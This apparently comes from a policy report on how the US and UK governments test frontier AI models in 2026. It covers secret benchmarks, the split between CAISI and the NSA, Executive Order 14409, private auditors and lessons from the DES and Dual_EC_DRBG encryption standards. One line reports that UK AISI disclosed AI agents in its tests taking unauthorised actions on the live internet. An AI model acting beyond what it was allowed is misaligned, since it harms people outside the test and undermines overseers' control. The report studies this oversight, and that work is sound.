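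For AI companies, gaps in the Act's coverage may be the more serious problem. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that experts see uncertainty about liability as a main reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools. It added that threats specific to AI are difficult to report because the Act predates generative AI. Daniel thinks the Act's definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he would like Congress to add distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that existing antitrust protections cover reports of poisoned training data. The Act would probably not help a company that wanted to tell its rivals about a user who kept asking how to grow a pathogen, because that isn't a cyber threat.

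### Are secret tests good science?

Secrecy has one scientific advantage. If a test's questions are public, they may end up in a model's training data, and the model can repeat the answers without being able to work them out. Suppose a model could work out the answers to half of any set of questions, but has memorised 20 of the answers on a 100-question test. It will get those 20 right and half of the other 80, for a score of 60 instead of 50.

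| Design | Can a company train on the questions? | What can outsiders check? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything public | Yes, even by accident | The method and every question | AgentCyberRange |
| Public method, secret questions | Only if they leak | The method, but not the marking | DualChem |
| Everything secret | Only if they leak | Almost nothing | The NNSA's tests of Claude |

Keeping the test questions secret gives most of the protection, and hiding the method too adds little. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes. If the answer key is wrong on 8 of the 100 questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score 92. An agency with a danger threshold of 95 would then never flag a model as dangerous, however capable models became.

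When evaluation methods are public, people can better judge what a score means. UK AISI disclosed an error that gave models a head start in its Zero Energy range, so readers could treat the results with more caution. If it had announced only that a model had beaten a hardened network, nobody outside the institute could have taken the error into account.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) argues that the government can keep its methods classified if it publishes its thresholds. American export rules did this for decades, stating, for example, how long an encryption key could be before a product needed review. Anyone can check a product's key length, but a model's hacking score depends on how many attempts and tokens the tester allows. A published hacking threshold would therefore mean little unless the government also published those conditions.

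De Mooy also wrote that the White House had reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments of models. CAISI's findings on the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out later that summer, so any such instruction had exceptions. If it applied only to American models, the public would see CAISI's assessments of foreign models but not of the American ones, which the government has more power to change.

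The need for secrecy also depends on whether someone can fix the problem. NIST noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of security improvements they had made after CAISI and UK AISI tested their systems. A description of a flaw is of little use to attackers once the company has fixed it. Testers could similarly replace some test questions each year and publish the old ones, so that outsiders could check the marking.

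This won't work for nuclear weapons, because the physics can't be changed and a question from 2026 may be just as revealing in 2050. Only other people with clearances can check a test on this subject, and they should come from outside the agency that wrote it. For example, the National Research Council found mathematical mistakes in the Department of Homeland Security's first bioterrorism assessment after the department had finished it.

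## Should a civilian body or an intelligence agency run the tests?

Until June 2026, a small civilian office in the Commerce Department led the US government's testing of AI models. President Trump then gave the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, the power to decide which models hack well enough to need special attention. The NSA was already helping the civilian office with its tests, and few people want either to work alone. People disagree about who should decide what counts as dangerous and who may tell the public.

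### The civilian centre

The Biden administration founded CAISI as the AI Safety Institute after an October 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office but kept the institute. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems.

CAISI can't compel a company to hand over a model, so it relies on agreements. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, bringing the total to five. The agreements cover testing before and after a model's release, as well as joint research. Meta has not signed one, and the Congressional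 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the first two agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

CAISI consults TRAINS, its taskforce of experts from other agencies, about weapons and foreign hackers. According to NIST, evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. In a test of nuclear knowledge, for example, a Livermore physicist could write the questions and mark the answers while CAISI's engineers ran the model. The NSA could likewise advise on hacking tests, but CAISI ran the programme and published the reports.

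### What Executive Order 14409 does

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He had rejected an earlier draft because he thought it would slow innovation. That draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

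The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for measuring how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director determines whether a model is covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Defense Department. The three bodies had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, while they designed the process, but the NSA director doesn't have to consult Commerce about whether a model is covered.

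The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether "such a determination" means choosing the threshold or judging a particular model. Most readers assume the NSA director does both.

The second part is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is over the threshold. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. They would include operators of essential services, who could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had anything as good.

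The government could see a model much earlier than 30 days before its public release, the period news reports often give. If a company plans to give a model to its trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, government access could start on 1 September, two months before the public release.

Thirty days is enough for some tests and too short for others. GPT-6 Astra's median run on UK AISI's hardest hacking range took 42.6 hours, so 12 runs would take about three weeks one after another, or two days if the testers had enough computing power to run them all at once. The laboratory trial with biology novices took eight weeks, not counting recruitment. The Brennan Center says nobody knows what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the testers had finished, or while they and the company still disagreed about a fix. Since the scheme is voluntary, the company could apparently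 release the model anyway.

The third part states that nothing in this section of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, although some critics argue that the framework amounts to licensing in practice. A company that declines to take part can still be given the label. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank: "The NSA makes that call through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest." The order also lets the government decide whether to share its assessment with the developer.

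Koopman is right about the text, but the NSA normally needs a company's cooperation to test an unreleased model. It can test a released one as any customer could. The order also attaches no penalty to the designation, so an unwanted one would do little harm unless officials or customers began to treat it as a warning.

The order doesn't specify who will carry out the tests. Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported in May that the NSA might handle the classified tests, but the final text provides only for access by "the Federal Government".

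### What happened after June

About a week after Trump signed the order, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. The Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, reports that CAISI was still testing models internally. In May, the White House had also told CAISI to take down the announcement of its three new agreements. Some officials were angry with Cairncross because they thought the order had created a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's powers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising the White House, worried that overzealous testing would slow companies down whoever ran it.

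The Journal also noted that CAISI was missing from the part about AI threats in a national-security memorandum that Trump had just issued. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) doesn't mention CAISI or the Commerce Department anywhere. Its scope helps explain the omission, since it mainly concerns AI that military and intelligence agencies use themselves. But one paragraph overlaps with some of CAISI's work. It directs the defence and energy departments, the intelligence chief and the NSA to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which may include sharing threat intelligence and joint red teaming. Another directs the NSA and the intelligence chief to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days, a deadline that fell in early October. Two government red teams could therefore ask a company for the same model, and the memorandum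 requires agencies to coordinate their approaches only "when practicable".

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August and has kept it confidential. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft but had not seen the details of the final version when officials invited them to a briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor expected the framework to mirror the tests already under way. It added that a company without an invitation would have to decide whether to join a scheme it knew little about. The framework doesn't appear to be classified, but a White House official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean the government would publish it, as tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* reports.

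At the briefing, the White House told developers that the scheme would not include open-weight models. The same day, Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

Excluding open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds. If testers find a problem in a closed model after its release, the company can tighten the safeguards or withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so testing before release is more valuable for open-weight models. In the White House's defence, Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models and would be unlikely to submit them, and there may be few American ones over the threshold so far. The second point may not hold for long, since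 Britain's NCSC expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

By late August it was unclear whether anyone was using the framework. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency wanted access to "all the models", but Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that this didn't establish whether companies had begun to submit any. In early September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted Astra and that the review had been "productive". He also talked about working closely with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere", which suggests that CAISI was still involved. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or reveal who took part.

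In the autumn, CAISI got its current name, which ends in "Super Intelligence". Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence" and has ordered the executive branch to use it (The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term*, 2026), so the name is little guide to what the centre now does.

The US center's position looked weak in November. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported on 8 November that the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. It also reported that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the center's findings could be softened to please the industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring it more attention and money.

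The centre published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in the summer and the DualChem chemistry test in October, so AP's description of it as having stopped publishing is slightly too strong. But neither publication reported on whether a particular new American model was dangerous.

Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer also has a role. By early December the force was meeting AI companies about their promises to police themselves. Overall, control has shifted towards security officials since June, though the public still doesn't know who runs the classified tests.

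### Who does which job

Testing involves several jobs, and the same body doesn't have to do them all.

| Job | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the tests | CAISI, with help from other agencies | Treasury, NSA and CISA, consulting NIST and others | UK AISI, with help from the NCSC |
| Decide which models are over a threshold | No public threshold | NSA director | No public threshold |
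| Run the tests | CAISI, sometimes with other agencies | Not specified | UK AISI |
| Publish the results | CAISI, until June 2026 | No duty to publish | UK AISI |

The NSA has the strongest claim to set the threshold for hacking. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a set of hacking tasks. CAISI can measure this as well as the NSA can, but the scores mean little until someone compares them with what real attackers would score. A criminal gang that already breaks into hospitals might score 55%, for example, and a foreign military unit 75%. The NSA watches both kinds of attacker, and it could also test its own hackers on the same tasks.

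The NSA could also build tests that nobody else can. If it knew of 20 undisclosed flaws in widely used software and a model found eight of them, the model could hardly have copied the answers from the internet. CAISI could run that test only if the NSA told it about the flaws, which the NSA would be reluctant to do. The NSA also has the cleared staff and secure buildings the test would require.

None of this helps with biology or chemistry, where the NSA has no special knowledge of how people make weapons. The order's benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but bad at hacking would not become a covered frontier model. CAISI covers biology and chemistry, and can call on the national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health through its taskforce. A hacking benchmark could also miss a model that attacks strangers without being asked. AP quotes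 the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who says testers have to examine every step an AI agent took, because the final answer can look right even when the agent made a huge mistake along the way.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told AP that treating safety as a national-security matter overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. That is a fair complaint about the government as a whole, but a weak reason to have CAISI run the tests, because CAISI also concentrates on national security.

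The NSA also has a use for the models it judges. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency has been testing Anthropic's Mythos on the defences of US military networks and has assessed how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The NSA would probably like to use any model over the threshold, and a lower threshold would bring more models into the scheme and give the agency an early look at them. The order calls for limits on how the government uses a model it receives under the scheme, which could prevent the NSA from spying with it during the review. Outsiders can't check whether they do, because the framework is secret.

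CAISI's main advantage is that it can publish its findings. A hospital choosing which model to install could not use a classified evaluation. In a June letter to Cairncross and the White House's science adviser, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let CAISI keep publishing (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also called the NSA's expertise "critical" and wanted the two bodies to work together.

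The NSA can publish too. In December it helped issue the joint statement on AI and cryptography, which gave a conclusion without the evidence for it. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, gave the tests, the scores and the method.

Companies seem to prefer CAISI. OpenAI has asked for it to have more money and responsibility, and Budd calls it a "trusted resource" for American developers. But companies also have a selfish reason to like a tester that can't set a binding threshold or stop a release, so their preference shows only that they would be more willing to cooperate with it. That still matters a great deal because both schemes are voluntary.

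Some foreign governments may also find it easier to work with a civilian body. British officials would have little difficulty working with an intelligence agency, because GCHQ has shared secrets with the NSA for decades. A testing institute in Japan or Singapore could compare methods with NIST without clearances, but might not want to explain to its public why it was sending results to an American spy agency.

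The best arrangement is probably for the NSA to set the hacking threshold and supply the secret tests, while CAISI runs everything else and publishes as much as it safely can. The order's text comes close to this, since it keeps NIST in a consulting role and doesn't forbid CAISI to test or publish. The instruction to stop publishing damaged the civilian approach more than anything in the order did.

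### Staff, pay and computing power

If each employee costs $250,000, including offices and equipment, CAISI's $10 million a year would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. The NSA is much larger, but its budget is secret, and it hasn't disclosed how many people it has testing AI models.

CAISI and the NSA both have trouble hiring. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and AI companies pay sought-after researchers several times as much. The June memorandum tells agencies to use special hiring and pay rules for AI specialists. It also orders work on a reserve of experts from outside government who could help when needed. Many of the best candidates would presumably work for AI companies, so the government would have to make sure that nobody from OpenAI, for example, tested an Anthropic model. New NSA staff also need clearances, while CAISI can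 start people on unclassified work straight away.

Computing power is a small expense for CAISI when a company runs the model on its own servers. Twelve runs like GPT-6 Astra's on UK AISI's hardest range would cost about $5,000. Most of the cost of testing is paying people to build the range and work out what the model did. In a classified environment, however, the government needs its own chips to run the model. The memorandum calls for a plan for secure AI computing facilities and a test range, but only if Congress provides the money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the executive order relies on existing funds and leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking will have.

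### Outside assessors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors to check the NSA's work. These research institutes depend on federal money but are run by contractors. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that they are meant to do work that neither government nor industry can do as well alone.

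Liu suggests four organisations: MITRE's national-security centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All have worked on AI and cybersecurity and have secure facilities and defence contracts. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for federal use.

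The centres would be independent of AI companies, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They would be much less independent of the NSA. The rules require each centre to have a long-term relationship with its sponsor, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors all four. The NSA itself sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre, so an assessor there who found the threshold badly wrong would have to tell the agency that pays for the centre. The Congressional Research Service writes only that the relationship is "presumed" to produce independent and objective advice.

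The government could reduce this problem by choosing a centre with a different sponsor. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are also federally funded research centres, but they answer to the Energy Department. They have cleared staff and secure computers, and a hacking specialist at Sandia would risk less by criticising the NSA.

If a second team had to test every model, it would also have to share the 30 days with the first. It would take less time for the second team to examine the benchmark itself once a year. It could check that the tasks are sound, the answers are right and the threshold corresponds to a real attacker. The National Research Council's review of the bioterrorism assessment is a precedent. An annual review would catch mistakes that affect the testing of all models, but not a mistake in the testing of just one.

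The research centres may also find it easier to hire people. Another Federation of American Scientists proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, argues that such a centre "can recruit competitively from the same pools as industry". The centres could plausibly recruit better than ordinary government offices because they aren't tied to the federal pay scale, but they would still struggle to match the leading AI companies. The proposed laboratory would be part of the Commerce Department, which would strengthen the civilian side, but setting it up would take far longer than adding a task to an existing contract.

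Liu's other recommendation has fewer drawbacks. She wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. A bank that gets a powerful model a month before its competitors can fix its systems first, so being chosen is worth money, but outsiders don't currently know how the government and the companies choose. An attacker would learn almost nothing from criteria such as running an essential service or having a competent security team.

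### The British arrangement

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry, and gets help from the security agencies. In the Zero Energy hacking test, UK AISI ran the test and published the scores, while the NCSC contributed its knowledge of real networks before and after the runs.

UK AISI has also published findings that embarrassed it. On 4 August, the day the White House briefed companies on its confidential framework, the institute disclosed that AI agents in its own tests had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. In December it published detailed results on how well two American models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, can hack. The US government had not published this information for either model.

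UK AISI's place in government does not fully explain how much it has published. It has a far larger budget than CAISI, which might also have published much more with similar funding and no orders to stop. Like CAISI, UK AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it for testing. The NCSC is part of an intelligence agency and regularly publishes advice and assessments, so the NSA could also give its AI testers more freedom to communicate with the public.

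### Private auditors

In late September 2026 Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a White House accord that relies on private auditors. The companies promised to set up internal controls and teams that monitor what their models can do, work with independent outside auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, and they want the committee, which will also judge whether they are keeping to the accord, to meet by 31 January 2027.

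The companies will hire the auditors themselves. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law specifies what those auditors must check, requires listed companies to publish the auditors' opinion and lets investors sue auditors who are negligent. The accord is voluntary, and AP reports that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor whether companies keep their promises. AP also notes that AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see and stop using them. A company that received a harsh report could choose a different auditor the following year.

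Auditors could still do things that a 30-day government test can't, such as visiting a company throughout the year, reading its incident logs and checking whether it ran the tests it had promised. They could also look at models that the company uses internally and never releases. These checks mostly concern honesty and procedure, and they don't require classified information.

But an auditor without a clearance can't judge how well the company's tests reflect agencies' classified knowledge about attackers. The accord's independent committee can't either, unless some of its members have clearances. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked AP what role government testing would have if companies were setting up internal systems and hiring their own evaluators. CAISI and the NSA could tell the auditors what to look for, but the government hasn't announced a plan to do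 this.

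## Can AI companies and security agencies trust each other?

An AI company often can't check a security agency's advice, because the evidence behind it is secret. People who make and use encryption have had the same problem since the 1970s. The NSA's experts know how to protect messages and how to break their encryption, and the agency has used that knowledge to strengthen one public standard and, almost certainly, to sabotage another.

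### Two encryption standards

In the early 1970s the US National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, asked for an encryption method to protect unclassified data. IBM submitted a design, and the bureau asked the NSA to examine it. The design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. It relies on eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, that replace one short string of ones and zeros with another. Neither IBM nor the NSA would explain how they had chosen the entries, and some cryptographers suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

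In fact the tables protected DES against an attack that nobody had yet published. In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker gets someone to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for patterns in how the results differ. DES scrambles each message in 16 rounds. If a pattern survives each round half the time, it survives all 16 about once in 65,000 pairs, often enough to help an attacker work out the key. If it survives each round only one time in eight, it survives all 16 about once in 280 trillion pairs. The tables in DES limit an attacker to roughly these lower odds.

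Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack around 1990. In 1994, Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed that his team had known about it twenty years earlier and had kept quiet after talking to the NSA. Coppersmith credited IBM's designers with the strength of the tables, while a declassified NSA history claims that the agency helped to strengthen them.

According to the same history, the NSA also tried to get the key shortened from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the compromise left 256 times fewer keys to try. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. With a 64-bit key, the same search would have taken about 20 months. The NSA had therefore helped protect DES against sophisticated attacks but left it open to anyone with enough computing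 power to try every key, and in 1977 few organisations had more computing power than the NSA.

The second standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, generates the random numbers from which computers make encryption keys. Someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The NSA wrote it, and NIST published it in 2006. It uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret number s that changes at every step. Multiplying a point by a number is easy on such a curve, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. Slightly simplified, each step gives:

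output = s × Q

next secret = s × P

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = d × Q. That person can take a single output and calculate:

d × output = d × s × Q = s × P = next secret

From then on they can predict everything the generator produces. The real standard drops a few bits from each output, so an attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

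Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007, but they couldn't show that anyone had d. The NSA could have removed the doubt by choosing the points through a public, repeatable procedure, but it hadn't. In 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had deliberately weakened encryption standards. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and dropped it the following year. In 2015 the equipment maker Juniper discovered that intruders had changed the code of its firewalls. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced Q with a point of their own, which let them exploit a weakness that had suited the NSA.

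DES and Dual_EC_DRBG both contained numbers that the NSA would not explain, so the two standards looked much the same to outsiders. Cryptographers took about 15 years to learn that the numbers in DES were helpful, and seven to get good evidence that those in Dual_EC_DRBG were not.

The same doubt applies to the NSA's advice in December 2026, after the AI companies' secret discoveries, to speed up the move to new encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency told operators of national-security systems to remove several methods that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not claim that anyone had broken them. Schneier (2026) writes in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the advice surprised him because the replacements are all relatively new. The NSA may know about a danger to the old methods, as it did with DES, but a suspicious reader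 would ask whether it knows about a weakness in the new ones.

Outsiders are at least better organised than they were in 1977. According to *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (Schneier, 2026), a new Cryptography Incident Review Group plans to examine any code-breaking results that AI systems find. Anthropic showed its latest findings to both the group and the government before publishing them, but the group can judge only what companies choose to show it.

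### A tester that wants to use the models

Advice about AI models could be just as hard to interpret. The NSA might tell a company that its hacking filter is too strict and can safely allow questions about a certain make of router. The agency may have found that the questions are harmless, or it may want a public model that helps its own hackers with that router. The company would receive the same advice in either case.

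The NSA has said openly that it wants to use AI. When its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, asked for access to "all the models" in August 2026, he added that the agency was "going to take advantage of that". Defense One noted that "access" could range from buying an ordinary subscription to running a model on the government's own computers. The following month, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate described how AI could help analysts sort the huge volume of communications and signals the agency collects, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.

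These uses give the agency a stake in the results of its tests. If it judges a model too dangerous for the public, it may still be able to use the model itself, and a model is more useful for spying when few others have it. But an agency that uses a model every day also learns things about it that a month of testing would miss. Kosiba also promised that people would check the NSA's use of AI against surveillance law. Those checks protect the people the agency might spy on, but they do little to show a company whether its tester is neutral.

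### Disclose a flaw or keep it?

The conflict is sharpest when a model finds a flaw in widely used software. The government can tell the software's maker, who will fix it, or stay quiet and use the flaw to break into foreign computers.

A board of officials from several departments decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret, under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process charter, which the White House published in 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA, and other agencies have five working days to register an interest. The board then considers how many people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for spying or police work. If the members can't agree, they vote. The charter favours disclosure, and each year the board must review any flaws it has kept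 secret.

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on nobody else finding it. The NSA used one flaw in Windows for years, and reportedly told Microsoft only after somebody had stolen the tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. Two months later WannaCry, an attack that the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, used the tool against computers without the fix, including many in British hospitals.

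AI makes it more likely that others will find a flaw that an agency is keeping secret. Suppose an adversary has a 5% chance each year of discovering it. The chance of discovery within two years is about 10%, which officials might reasonably accept. If AI raises the yearly chance to 60%, the two-year chance rises to 84%. Keeping a flaw secret is especially unwise if an unreleased model found it during a government test, since anyone who gets the model after its release could find it too.

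The public can't see how well the process works. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its review, but it didn't say how long it had used them before disclosing them. The government's first public count, for 2023, listed 39 disclosures but left out the number of flaws the government had kept secret. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak would count as a flaw under rules written for ordinary software.

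Under the charter, agreements with private partners can restrict what the government does with a software flaw. A company could therefore refuse to hand over a model until the NSA agreed to tell software makers about every flaw the model found in their products.

### What the order promises companies

The executive order offers companies some protection on paper. Submitting a model is voluntary, the order does not authorise licensing, and the framework is supposed to limit how the government uses the models it receives. But the government keeps the framework confidential, and a company can rarely enforce an executive order in court.

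Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't state what happens to the government's access when the 30 days end, define a "trusted partner", or limit how long the partners' early access can last. If the developer agrees, a model could stay with the government and a few chosen firms indefinitely.

The framework was still unpublished in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a company that joined might have to withhold a new model from UK AISI, which has published far more of its results than the American agencies have.

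### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Companies also judge the government by how it has treated them, and in 2026 Anthropic had the worst experience. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. He issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The designation lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work.

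Hegseth relied on two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic under the first law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national-security system. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

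On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes the difference largely to this law's wording, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The majority decided that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. It also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law required before it acted, but that this hadn't affected the outcome. The dissenting judge thought the second law required malice too.

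The government's evidence was fairly thin. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivering it, and by then Anthropic had resolved the refusals.

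Still, the Pentagon's worry is understandable. A commander who relies on a model during an operation can't have it refuse halfway through, and the court accepted that lives could depend on this. But the Pentagon could have dealt with the problem by buying from another company, without calling Anthropic a danger to national security.

The ruling creates a difficulty for anyone who works on safeguards, because a government scientist who studies pathogens or malicious software asks many of the questions that a safeguard ought to block when a stranger asks them. The NNSA helped Anthropic teach its systems to spot dangerous conversations, and the Pentagon then used Claude's refusals as evidence against the company. Seventeen former security officials who served under presidents of both parties asked the full appeals court to reconsider. They warned that no company could promise safe products if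 "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to such a designation.

A think tank aligned with Trump has also backed the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own warnings about advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the government urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's suit (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

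Other companies will notice that one part of the government can punish a firm while another depends on it. The NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos under special arrangements during the dispute. A company can't assume that a good relationship with government testers will protect it from the rest of the government.

### The head of CAISI

In April the White House abruptly asked the director of the CAISI testing centre, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only a few days in the job. Some officials believed the feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Hindustan Times. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been acting director, the Associated Press reported.

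The White House could have had a legitimate motive, because a director who had recently worked for Anthropic would have been testing its models and those of its competitors, and the competitors might have objected. But the usual remedy for such a conflict of interest is to keep the director out of decisions about his former employer, and officials presumably knew where he had worked when they hired him. The episode also makes it harder to recruit the next director, because the people who know most about testing these models tend to have worked for the companies that make them.

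### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to require Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that another company had apparently warned the department about a loophole in the models' safeguards, which foreign adversaries could use to find flaws in software.

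Anthropic withdrew the models from all public users, presumably because it couldn't reliably check their citizenship. Even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 for a time. The government had lifted the restrictions by late August. Its new classified tests didn't exist yet, so they played no part in these events.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' names with the government, whereas PYMNTS reported that the administration had approved them. According to RANE, a risk-analysis firm, OpenAI also made clear that it did not want releases to keep working this way in the long run. On 8 July, after a 12-day delay, the administration agreed to a general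 release.

### Has voluntary access become licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these events amount to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Its author, the same Adam Conner who asked about the framework in October, thinks OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6 because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. He fears that a president could use this power to reward friends, for example by giving one political party early access before an election.

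People who dislike regulation have made a similar complaint. Before Trump signed the order, Lawfare described their fear that a voluntary review could become licensing and let China take the lead. These critics wanted the government to do less, whereas Conner wants Congress to give it a clear but limited power.

It is easier to judge the claim if the voluntary framework and the export controls are considered separately.

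| | An ordinary licence | The voluntary framework | The June export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company go ahead without approval? | No | Yes | Not with foreign users |
| Does the public know the criteria? | Usually | No | No |
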